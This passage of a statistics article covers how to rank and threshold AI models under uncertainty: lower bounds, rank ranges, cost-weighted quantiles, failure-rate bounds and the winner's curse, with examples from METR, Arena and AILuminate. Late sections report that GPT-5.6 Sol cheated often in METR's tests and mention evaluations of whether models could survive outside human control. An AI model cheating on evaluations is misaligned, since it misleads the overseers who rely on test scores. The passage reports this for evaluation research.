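Supporters of best estimates can choose a standard of their own, the average loss over all the situations that the prior considers possible. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a doctoral thesis, proves that picking the option with the highest posterior mean minimises this average, and that no pessimistic rule can beat it. The argument is short. Given the data, the expected loss from choosing model j is

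E[best model's true rate | data] − E[model j's true rate | data]

The first term is the same whichever model the buyer picks. The second is j's posterior mean, so the loss is smallest for the model with the highest posterior mean. The width of the interval does not affect the choice, because overestimates and underestimates of the same size cancel out.

*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) gives an example in which pessimism selects an option that is probably worse. Adapted to test scores, the example has one model that certainly passes 80% of items and several others that each have an expected pass rate of 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A rule that subtracts slightly more than two standard deviations picks the 80% model, although each of the others has about a 98% chance of being better. With a larger penalty, the rule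 could pick the certain model even if the gap in expected pass rates were wider. Petrik and colleagues measure the loss that a buyer will, with high probability, not exceed. By that measure, choosing the highest posterior mean also did better than a standard lower-bound method in their simulations. They tried to improve the lower-bound method by tuning its penalty, but found no value that made it the better choice. They accept that a lower bound is right for someone who wants to limit how bad the chosen option could be and doesn't mind missing a better one.

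The choice between A and B matters less. A cautious buyer who picks A gives up 0.3 points on average if the prior is weighted as 20 items, and a buyer who picks B gives up 1.5 if it is weighted as 40.

Aouali's result assumes that the prior is correct, meaning that the true pass rates are random draws from it. He reports that his method still worked well when the prior was somewhat wrong, but he has no guarantee for that case. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) describes the same trade-off for its Bayesian method. The method needs no pessimistic penalty, but its guarantee limits the average loss rather than the worst-case loss.

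The leaderboard with one established model and 20 newcomers, each with a true pass rate of 85%, shows how a wrong prior can affect rankings. A prior worth 20 items implies more variation between models than there is among these newcomers, and a newcomer still takes first place about 63% of the time. With a prior worth 40 items, no newcomer ever does, because even one that passed 30 out of 30 items would rank just behind the established model.

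### What shrinkage has changed in AI evaluations

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on when evaluators can end a test early, used shrinkage to check whether stopping early had distorted the results. It divided the data into nine groups and analysed each separately. Six showed a negligible effect and three were inconclusive. The paper then fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior and all nine effects together and moves the noisiest groups furthest towards the common average. In this model, all nine groups showed a negligible effect. Most of the added certainty about the three inconclusive groups came from the other six, so it depends on the assumption that the nine groups are alike.

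*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) gives an example in which the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Two simulated models take three tests, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The first model's true pass rate is 50% on each. The second is better only on the smallest test, where its true rate is 52.5% but it scores 57.5% by chance. Without a prior, the 95% interval for the first model's average minus the second's runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, so the comparison is undecided. With a hierarchical model, the interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3, and the second model correctly comes out ahead.

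But the prior in this example carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per test, and it is centred on 50% for the first model and 52.5% for the second, so it favours the right answer before either model has answered a question. On the smallest test, 200 real answers move the second model's estimate only from 52.5% to 52.7%. A prior of the same strength centred on 50% for both models would give an interval of roughly −1.0 to +0.7, which would leave the comparison undecided again.

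Results from other models are a more defensible source for a prior. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, a Tencent study, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) tested six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions and used them as reference points. Their method calculates the probability that a new model's ability falls between each neighbouring pair of reference models. With all 50 questions, it placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions, the most likely position had a probability of at least 65% for every model tested, but with ten or fewer it fell below 50%. The method assumes that a new model's chance of answering each question correctly is midway between those of its two neighbours, which would be wrong for a model with unusual strengths.

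Hariri and colleagues tested the previous version's results as a prior for a new release. They simulated eight models with 30 questions each, then altered every model slightly, which changed the true ranking in about 86% of cases. When the altered models had made only a few attempts at each question, including some of the old results made the ranking more accurate. When there were more new attempts, the priors built on the most old data made the ranking less accurate than using no old results.

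## The case for reporting a range of ranks

Model B leads on observed scores, Model A leads on Wilson lower bounds, and shrinkage estimates can put either first, depending on the prior. A publisher could take this as a reason not to rank one above the other. The textbook 95% interval for the difference between their scores extends from a 2.2-point lead for A to an 11.5-point lead for B, so the data are compatible with either order.

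Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, argue for publishing only as much of the order as the data support. They call a pair of models resolved if a confidence interval for the difference between them excludes zero. This produces a partial order, which puts some models above others and leaves unresolved pairs undecided. They reason that people act on rankings, so a buyer who trusts an order produced by chance may switch models for no benefit or reject one that is as good as the winner.

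### Why one interval per model is not enough

A 95% interval for one model's pass rate doesn't by itself show whether that model is the best, because that depends on the other models too. Suppose ten models each take a separate test of 500 items. The best has a true pass rate of 85%, and the other nine have 84%. Each model's interval contains its true rate about 95% of the time, but the best model ranks first less than a quarter of the time.

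*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, measured how often the model with the highest score was also the best over the whole population of prompts. It resampled the prompts in data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models, and found rates ranging from 0% to 58%. These rates count a winner that is only slightly worse than the best model as a failure, so they don't show how much a user would lose by trusting the ranking.

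Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is also a poor test of whether the models differ. If both scores have the same standard error, the 95% intervals stop overlapping once the gap reaches 3.92 standard errors. A 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap reaches 2.77 standard errors if the models faced different items, or 1.96 if they faced the same items and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Two models can therefore differ even when their intervals overlap. With many models, some equally good ones are also likely to have intervals that don't overlap. Among 100 equally good models tested on different items, this would happen for about 28 of the 4,950 pairs. Avelar Menendez and colleagues conclude that ranks inferred from separate intervals are generally invalid, since the resulting ranges can be too wide or too narrow.

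### Arena's rank spread

Arena's current ranking rule, published in November 2025 when the site was called LMArena, uses a separate interval for each model's score. Arena calls a model's position by score its raw rank, and the range of positions it could hold its rank spread. The best rank in the spread assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom of its own. The worst rank assumes the reverse. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

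The rule works on pass rates as well. Suppose a third model, C, has passed 430 of 500 items.

| | Items passed | Wilson 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 29 of 30 | 83.3% to 99.4% | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Model A | 460 of 500 | 89.3% to 94.1% | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Model C | 430 of 500 | 82.7% to 88.8% | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Model B has the highest score, but its range of ranks covers every position. A's interval lies entirely above C's, so they would rank first and second without B. Including B makes both of their ranges contain second place, so A and C count as tied. A partial order avoids this by placing A above C and leaving B's position relative to both undecided.

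With 90 items at its current pass rate, B would secure first place under pessimistic ranking. Under this rule, its range of ranks would not narrow to first place alone until it had been tested on more than 300.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no change to the rule up to 26 October 2026. This is weak evidence that the rule stayed the same, since the log doesn't mention its introduction either. According to the log, spreads are wide partly because since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to votes from more common kinds of pairing, to make up for new models having few votes. This widens the intervals and produces more ties.

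Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, used Arena votes on 45 models to compare Arena's spreads with ranges designed to contain each model's true rank at least 95% of the time. The two methods gave the same range for 23 models. The stricter method gave a wider range for 21, by at most five positions, and a narrower range for one. Arena's shortcut therefore made little difference here, but every model had more than 2,000 votes, so the result may not hold for models with few votes.

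### A set of possible winners

*The Leaderboard Lottery* recommends Multiple Comparisons with the Best, which starts with every model as a possible winner and removes any that clearly trails another. In a typical bootstrap version, the evaluator draws a new set of items at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and uses the same draw for every model. The evaluator then recalculates the gaps between models and records how far each has moved. After thousands of draws, the evaluator can choose a margin that the largest movement in a draw exceeds only 5% of the time, and remove any model that trails another by more than this margin.

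The set leaves out the best model only if chance puts that model behind some rival by more than the margin. The set therefore contains the best model about 95% of the time or more, however many models there are. In the paper's tests on six leaderboard tasks, the sets met this standard and contained between 8 and 35 models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) groups models into tiers by their rank intervals and puts 13 of 173 models in the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified.

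The bootstrap version requires a score for every model on every item, which A, B and C don't have. When models are scored on separate samples, an evaluator can calculate a margin for each pair from the two standard errors. C trails A by 6.0 points, more than the margin of 3.9, so the evaluator removes C from the set. A trails B by 4.7 points, less than the margin of 6.8, so both remain.

### Ranges across many tasks

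A model can be strong on one kind of task and weak on another, so even a precise overall rank may be a poor guide to a particular use. Neuhof and Benjamini address this in two stages.

The first stage gives each model a range of ranks on each task. It tests every pair of models on the items they share and uses Holm's procedure to correct for the number of tests. If a model has K rivals, the strongest result must pass a threshold K times stricter than usual, the next one K − 1 times stricter, and so on until one fails. The model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In simulations with tied models, these ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for ranges from an ordinary bootstrap.

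The second stage predicts the model's rank on a new task of the same kind. It sorts the best ranks from all the tasks, discards a fixed share of the most extreme, and does the same with the worst ranks. Discarding more ranks narrows the range but weakens the guarantee. Neuhof and Benjamini chose a setting that guarantees only 45% coverage on a new task. Raising this to 90%, with 5% allowed for errors at each stage, would take at least 39 tasks. Adding tasks beyond that does not necessarily narrow the range, because the range reflects real variation between tasks as well as chance error.

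One study applied the method to 15 language models on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. The models fell into several distinct groups in high school macroeconomics, but the data did not support any order in abstract algebra. A leaderboard that averages the two subjects hides this difference.

### Ranges from sparse and uneven votes

Pairwise votes don't require every model to answer the same prompts. Avelar Menendez and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model so that a model's strength depends on the kind of prompt, then computed intervals for the differences in strength. They applied this to ten models in a set of about 140,000 Arena votes. On prompts tagged only as creative writing, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, but its range of ranks was 1 to 7. Grok-4 ranked first on prompts tagged only as specific, and its range included only rank 1.

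Each of these ranges has 95% coverage on its own, which suits someone asking about a single model. A buyer who scans ten models and ten tags for a clear winner relies on 100 ranges, and up to five of them can be expected to miss the true rank. Avelar Menendez and colleagues also offer wider ranges that together contain all ten models' true ranks at least 95% of the time, but only within a single tag. A buyer who scans every tag would need still wider ranges.

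Dividing votes among prompt categories leaves few in each. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) addresses this by assuming that a few underlying skills explain how models perform on every task, so votes on programming can help rank models on mathematics. For each task, the method classifies a model as inside the top ten, outside it, or unresolved.

Li and colleagues tested this on 81,150 Arena votes covering 30 models and ten tasks, and followed one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, through all ten. By pooling data across tasks, they could determine whether it belonged in the top ten in 87% of cases, compared with 61% when they analysed each task separately. With a fifth of the votes, the figures were 22% and 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the top three on every task, which makes it unusually easy to place. With all the votes, pooling gave it a wider range on mathematics than the separate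 analysis did.

AI judges can also make up for missing human votes. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combined human and GPT-4 votes to build sets of possible ranks. GPT-4 votes alone gave more certain ranks, but for 7 of 12 models, including the top two, the most likely rank differed from the one based on human votes. A narrow range can therefore be inaccurate if the votes are biased.

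The methods differ in how much shared testing they require.

| Method | Result | Must models face the same items? |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's rank spread | Best and worst rank for each model | No, but their scores must be on a common scale |
| Multiple Comparisons with the Best, with a shared bootstrap | Set of possible winners | Yes |
| Neuhof and Benjamini | Range for each task and for a new task | Yes in the standard version, and every model must take every task |
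| Avelar Menendez and colleagues | Ranges and a partial order | No, but a chain of comparisons must connect all the models |
| Li and colleagues | Ranges and top-ten verdicts | No, but the theory assumes that all pairs meet about equally often |

The last condition is a serious limitation when coverage is uneven. Li and colleagues allow some imbalance, but their guarantee doesn't cover leaderboards where many pairs of models have never been compared directly.

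### When somebody still has to choose

A buyer usually needs one model, and a regulator has to approve or refuse a system. A range of ranks may leave both without an answer. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, with 50 models and few votes per task, the average range was almost 37 positions wide.

Models with little testing widen the range of ranks. A model that has passed its only item has a Wilson interval from 20.7% to 100%, so its best possible rank is first, however well the others do. It also adds one to the worst possible rank of every other model. Ten such models would change Model A's range from "1 to 2" to "1 to 12", even with no new evidence about A.

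Arena limits this damage with an entry requirement. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it lists a model only once the model's rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If Arena collected those votes before the model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Supporters of ranges can also reply that an undecided order is useful to a buyer. If the data do not show that a rival is better, the buyer can keep the current model or pick the cheapest of the leading group. This is good advice when the models are nearly equal. In Neuhof and Benjamini's Arena data, the models in second to seventh place all had ranges of 2 to 7 or 2 to 8, and only 13 points separated their scores. The highest-scoring of them would win about 52% of votes against the lowest-scoring.

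Model B's range is wide for a different reason. Its true pass rate could be well above or below A's, so picking B because it is cheap would be risky. The range alone doesn't distinguish this case from a near-tie. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend publishing the scores alongside the ranges, and when coverage is uneven, readers also need the score intervals.

A regulator could go further and use Li and colleagues' three verdicts to approve only models with a confirmed place in the top group, requiring more testing for unresolved cases. Uncertainty about a model's rank would then not help it get approved. In the three-model example, A has a confirmed place in the top two, but B does not.

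A range of ranks still lets readers rank models pessimistically, by their worst possible rank. Under Arena's rule, a model's worst possible rank is the number of models, itself included, whose upper bounds are above its lower bound. A model with a higher lower bound therefore has an equal or better worst rank. Apart from ties, ordering models by worst rank is the same as ordering them by lower bound, and ordering them by best rank is the same as ordering them by upper bound. Publishing the range lets readers choose which to use, and they may know better than the leaderboard's operator how much harm a mistake would do.

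## What a wrong ranking costs, and which error is worse in safety tests

Ranking a weak model too high and ranking a strong model too low rarely do equal harm. An evaluator who can estimate the ratio of the two harms can work out which point of the interval to rank by.

### The quantile rule

In 2009, Miller advised web programmers to rank items by a lower confidence bound, taking the confidence level as given. *Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) called that bound a "hack" and derived a replacement from the losses that errors cause.

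The method starts with the evaluator deciding where a single model belongs in a list of models whose true pass rates the evaluator already knows. Suppose the evaluator places the model at X, and its true rate is x. The loss is L × (X − x) if X is too high and x − X if X is too low, so overrating a model is L times as bad as underrating it by the same amount.

Raising X by a tiny amount d adds L × d to the loss if the true rate is below X, and takes d off the loss if it is above. Let F(X) be the posterior probability that the true rate is below X. The expected loss is smallest where the two effects balance:

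L × F(X) = 1 − F(X), which gives F(X) = 1/(1 + L)

The evaluator should therefore rank each model by the 1/(1 + L) quantile of its posterior. The true rate has a 1/(1 + L) chance of falling below this value. If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1 and this value is the median. The table shows the result for the running example, with a prior that treats every pass rate as equally likely.

| L | Quantile | Model A (460 of 500) | Model B (29 of 30) |
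|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| 39 | 2.5% | 89.3% | 83.3% |

The models swap places when L is about 3.7. Miller suggests 5 as a reasonable value, which puts A first.

The last row is the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval. Ranking by it treats overrating a model as 39 times as bad as underrating it. The Xbox Live rule of subtracting three standard deviations implies a ratio of about 740. Those ratios may be right for some decisions, but the fact that a confidence level is conventional is not evidence that they are. The choice of ratio also affects how much testing a new model needs before it can move up the ranking. If B went on to pass 58 of 60 items, it would overtake A at L = 5 but not at L = 39.

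The ranking depends as much on the prior as on how bad each error is. If the prior is worth 20 items and centred on 85%, A overtakes B at an L of about 1.6. Two evaluators with different priors can therefore rank A and B differently even if they agree on how bad each error is.

Miller's rule suits a published score better than a ranking. Moving B up a ranking means moving A down, and the evaluator doesn't know either true rate. Suppose that wrongly putting B first is L times as bad as wrongly putting A first, regardless of the gap between their true rates. B should come first only if the probability that it is the better model exceeds L/(1 + L). With the uniform prior that probability is about 72%, so A should come first if L is above about 2.6.

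The rule is consistent with Aouali's proof in favour of the posterior mean, which is still the right guide if every extra failure does a buyer the same amount of harm. A lower quantile makes sense when harm grows faster than the failure rate, or when a publisher loses more by praising a bad model than by overlooking a good one.

### Why zero failures doesn't mean a zero failure rate

Safety tests often report failure rates, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model agrees to help with. The cautious figure is then the upper bound. For a test with two outcomes, this is one minus the lower bound on the pass rate, so if B passes at least 83.3% of safety items, it fails at most 16.7%.

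The distinction between an observed rate and a bound matters most when failures are rare. If a model's true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A system with no failures on 50 items could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

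Suppose Model D has had no failures in 50 tests and Model E has had 8 in 2,000.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 of 50 | 8 of 2,000 |
| Observed failure rate | 0% | 0.4% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 5.8% | 0.7% |

D has the better record, but its upper bound is eight times E's. If each model received a million requests like those in the test, the bounds would allow about 58,000 failures from D and 7,200 from E. D would need about 415 tests without a failure to bring its bound below E's.

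With a prior equivalent to one failure in 200 items, a shrinkage estimate gives the two models almost equal failure rates, 0.40% for D and 0.41% for E. The reason to prefer E is the harm D could do if its true failure rate is much higher than that, which its short record cannot rule out. This reason is weak if failures do little harm and are easy to reverse, but strong if one failure could help somebody make a weapon.

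The formula also assumes that the evaluator detects every failure. Many safety tests use software to judge the responses, and it can miss failures. If it misses a fifth of them, D's upper bound rises from 5.8% to 7.3%.

Testing the same prompt a few times gives very little protection. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) took three responses to each prompt and counted the prompts on which a model never failed. The paper warns that this count does not measure reliability under sustained use. Three independent safe responses to a prompt would still leave an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate. These responses were far from independent, because the evaluators set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero.

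### When a high score is the danger

Some tests measure abilities that make a model more dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. For these tests, the cautious figure is the upper bound on the pass rate.

If the 500 and 30 items in the running example were hacking tasks, a security company choosing a tool might rank by lower bounds and put A first. A regulator worried about misuse would rank by upper bounds, which are 94.1% for A and 99.4% for B, and would treat B as the greater hazard. The two rankings differ because 30 results are too few to show either that B is dependable or that it is harmless.

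Upper bounds on ability also need harder items. An evaluator can show that a model has at least a certain ability by giving it tasks at that level, but can show its limit only with tasks it fails. If a model passes every item, its upper bound is 100% no matter how many items there are.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, had this problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on its capabilities. The model failed some, but METR concluded that these tasks could not provide a bound and that it would need to build more hard tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

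The shortage of hard tasks makes the intervals lopsided. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A buyer who used the lower end would divide the estimate by a little more than two, while a regulator who used the upper end would multiply it by more than five.

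That upper end is also the least trustworthy part of the interval. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The second result matters more when the upper end is used for safety, since it suggests that the published bounds are too low.

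### Near-duplicate items

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. They aren't if an evaluator makes 50 prompts by writing ten and rewording each four times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so these 50 prompts provide less information than 50 independent ones would.

Suppose the items come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ. The number of independent items that would give the same precision is roughly

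n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If Model D's 50 items are ten requests in five wordings each, and the correlation between results for the same request is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 17 independent items. D's upper bound then rises from 5.8% to about 16%. If the five wordings always succeed or fail together, the bound is 26%.

Clustering can reverse a pessimistic ranking. Suppose A's 500 items are 25 groups of 20 similar tasks, again with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, while B's 30 items are unrelated. A's items are then worth about 48 independent ones, and its Wilson lower bound falls from 89.3% to 80.8%. B's stays at 83.3%, so B now ranks first.

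Repeated attempts at the same task are an extreme case. METR runs each model six times on every task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about 0.67. Six runs of one task then give about as much information as 1.4 runs of different tasks.

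Resampling whole groups of results instead of single results corrects the interval. If an evaluator draws tasks at random and keeps all the runs of each task together, the interval reflects how much the score depends on which tasks were in the test. The same method works for families of reworded prompts, but it cannot account for types of task that nobody included.

That omission matters most for claims of very high reliability. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The 3/n rule gives the same number, because 300 tasks without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. METR adds that a less varied set might leave out the kind of task the model would fail in actual use. Faulty tasks cause the opposite error, making a model look less reliable than it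 is. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of design mistakes, no model can score above 98%, and even a perfect one will seem to fall short of 99%.

### Checking each model against a threshold

A regulator, or a developer deciding whether to release a model, may not need a ranking. They need to know whether the model's failure rate is below some limit, which doesn't depend on how other models performed.

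Bounds have a clearer meaning here. Suppose a regulator approves a model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is below 1%. A model whose true rate is 1% or higher then has at most a 5% chance of approval, however many items the test contains. Model E qualifies with a bound of 0.7%, but Model D doesn't and would need more testing.

A Model F with 60 failures in 2,000 tests would have an upper bound of 3.7%, so a ranking by upper bounds would put it ahead of D, whose upper bound is 5.8%. But F's one-sided lower bound would be 2.4%, so the regulator could be fairly sure that F exceeds the limit, while D may be well within it. A threshold test can instead reject F and leave D undecided.

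Unequal costs determine the confidence level, much as they do in Miller's rule. Let P be the probability that the model's true rate is above the limit, and suppose that approving a bad model costs L times as much as refusing a good one. Approving has an expected cost of L × P, and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − P. The regulator should approve only if

P < 1/(1 + L)

A one-sided 95% standard corresponds to an L of 19. For a failure that could cause a disaster, 19 looks far too low. Raising L adds relatively few tests, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of L. For a model with no failures and a limit of 1%, an L of 19 takes about 300 tests, and an L of 999 takes about 690.

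Strict limits also block good models, especially when tests are short. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate. With 299 items, it qualifies at the 95% level only if it has no failures, which has a 22% chance of happening. With 2,000 items, it can have up to 12 failures and still qualify, which raises its chance of qualifying to 79%. A regulator who counts only bad approvals as errors will miss these wrongful rejections.

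Which items happen to be in the test also matters more for a threshold than for a ranking. When two models attempt the same tasks, much of the sampling error cancels, and METR notes that its intervals for comparisons between models are somewhat narrower as a result. None of that error cancels when one model is compared with a fixed limit, so the regulator has to allow for the full width of the interval.

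A low upper bound still applies only to situations like those in the test, and it doesn't cover hazard categories that nobody tested. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) offers a checklist that includes measuring uncertainty systematically and setting explicit safety margins when extrapolating from test results to real use. Setting the margins is harder, because evaluators have no formula for how much real use will differ from the test.

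### What evaluators and laboratories do

Official practice varies, and much of it doesn't use either end of an interval to make the decision.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each chat system one of five grades based on the share of its responses that break the benchmark's safety rules. "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1%. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from two small open-weight models. "Very Good", for example, requires fewer than half as many violations as the reference.

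MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, most of them from 2024, each with a grade based on its observed rate and no interval. Four are graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The page describes "significant uncertainty" from the choice of prompts, errors by the software judge, and variation in a system's responses. The judge is the largest known source of error, and a system's range of plausible results can span more than one grade.

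Since all systems take the same test, ranking them by upper bounds would not change their order, but using those bounds for grading could change their grades. The official test has 12,000 private prompts, so an observed rate of 0.1% means 12 violations. A system with a true rate of 0.15% would have about a 9% chance of getting 12 or fewer. If MLCommons required the one-sided 95% upper bound to be below 0.1%, a system could have at most six violations, even if all the prompts were independent and the judge made no mistakes.

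METR has used the upper end of its estimates to assess risk. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered whether models developed over the next six months could dramatically speed up AI research or survive on their own outside human control. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times, calculated a current horizon and a growth rate from each sample, and projected each horizon forward. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose these dangers, and concluded that the risk was low.

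METR also checked whether it had underestimated the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, both within the original interval. The projection turned out to be less unlikely than a 97.5th percentile might suggest, since the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours by March 2026. That model came from a different company and METR had changed its set of tasks, so this isn't a direct test of the projection, but it is a reason not to treat such a bound as a ceiling for the whole industry.

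The approach failed in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often in METR's tests than any earlier public model. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

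METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. The upper end of that interval is 40 hours, but a different scoring decision moves the central estimate far above it. No choice of confidence level would have accounted for this, because the interval allows for chance but not for disagreement about what counts as a pass. METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) stated its conclusion in words, saying that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

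The laboratories' own threshold decisions are also overall judgements. OpenAI treats the GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so it applies extra safeguards. In cybersecurity it places them below "Critical", its top level, partly because they could not complete some attacks in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Anthropic bases this judgement on a range of evaluations and on weaknesses that it had already considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

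The same document says that Anthropic's internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. That wording leaves open whether a doubling must be shown or ruled out, and a noisy measure can fail to show a doubling that has happened. A cautious test would require the upper bound on the speed-up to be below two. Anthropic also has other evidence, including external tests and its view that the model is far from able to replace its researchers.

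Government guidance in the United States has so far concentrated on measuring uncertainty well. NIST shows how statistical models can separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate the difficulty of items. A second document, still a draft in March 2026, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A regulator with such a report still has to decide how much worse it would be to approve a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

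## Whether lower bounds correct the winner's inflated score

The top model on a leaderboard performs worse, on average, than its score, even if nobody has manipulated the scores and the test items are a fair sample. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Ranking by lower bounds marks down uncertain scores, which can help a buyer pick a good model, but it doesn't necessarily give an accurate estimate of how good that model is.

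### Why the top score is too high

A model's observed score is its true pass rate plus a chance error. If the items are a random sample, the error averages zero for each model. But a model is more likely to come first when its error is positive, so the highest score tends to be too high.

Suppose ten models all have a true pass rate of 80%, and each takes a separate test of 100 items. The standard error of each score is 4 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top score averages about 86%, 6 points above the winner's true rate. With 100 such models, the top score averages about 89%.

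Real differences between models reduce the inflation, because the top model is then more likely to have won on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. When the candidates' errors are independent, their formula for the average overstatement reduces to

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

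Here e is the standard error of each score, s is the standard deviation of the true pass rates, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates (κ is 1.54 for ten). If the ten models' true rates had a standard deviation of 4 points, the overstatement would be 4.4 points instead of 6. Giving each model 400 items would then reduce the overstatement to 1.4 points.

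The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Harrison and March (1984) described the same effect in management decisions as "postdecision surprise", and Smith and Winkler named it the "optimizer's curse" in their 2006 paper of the same title. In one of the paper's examples, the true values of three options are spaced one standard error apart. The paper gave the average disappointment with the chosen option as 0.22 standard errors, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised to 0.54. The best option is chosen 73% of the time. When the spacing is three standard errors, it is chosen 98% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

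Uneven coverage makes the winner's curse worse for models tested on fewer items. Suppose again that ten models have a true pass rate of 80%, but five were tested on 50 items each and five on 2,000. One of the models tested on 50 items has the highest score about 94% of the time, and the top score is on average more than 6 points too high.

If Models A and B both had a true pass rate of 92%, the higher of their two scores would also be too high, by about 2 points on average. The inflation would average about 0.2 points when A scored higher and about 3.6 points when B did.

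### What a lower bound does to the winner

Ranking by Wilson lower bounds largely stops barely tested models from winning by luck. In the example with ten equally good models, a model that scores 80% has a lower bound of 67.0% if it was tested on 50 items and 78.2% if it was tested on 2,000. Ranked by these bounds, a barely tested model comes first only about 11% of the time.

A rule that favoured neither group would put a barely tested model first 50% of the time. The lower bound therefore ranks equally good models largely by how much they were tested. This doesn't hurt a buyer when the models are equal, but it does when the barely tested ones are better. If the five barely tested models had a true pass rate of 84%, one of the weaker, well-tested models would still come first about 62% of the time.

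The lower bound also doesn't accurately estimate the winner's true performance. The next table again uses models that have each been tested on 100 items and have a true pass rate of 80%.

| Number of models | Average top score | Wilson lower bound for that score | Error in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 71.1% | 8.9 points too low |
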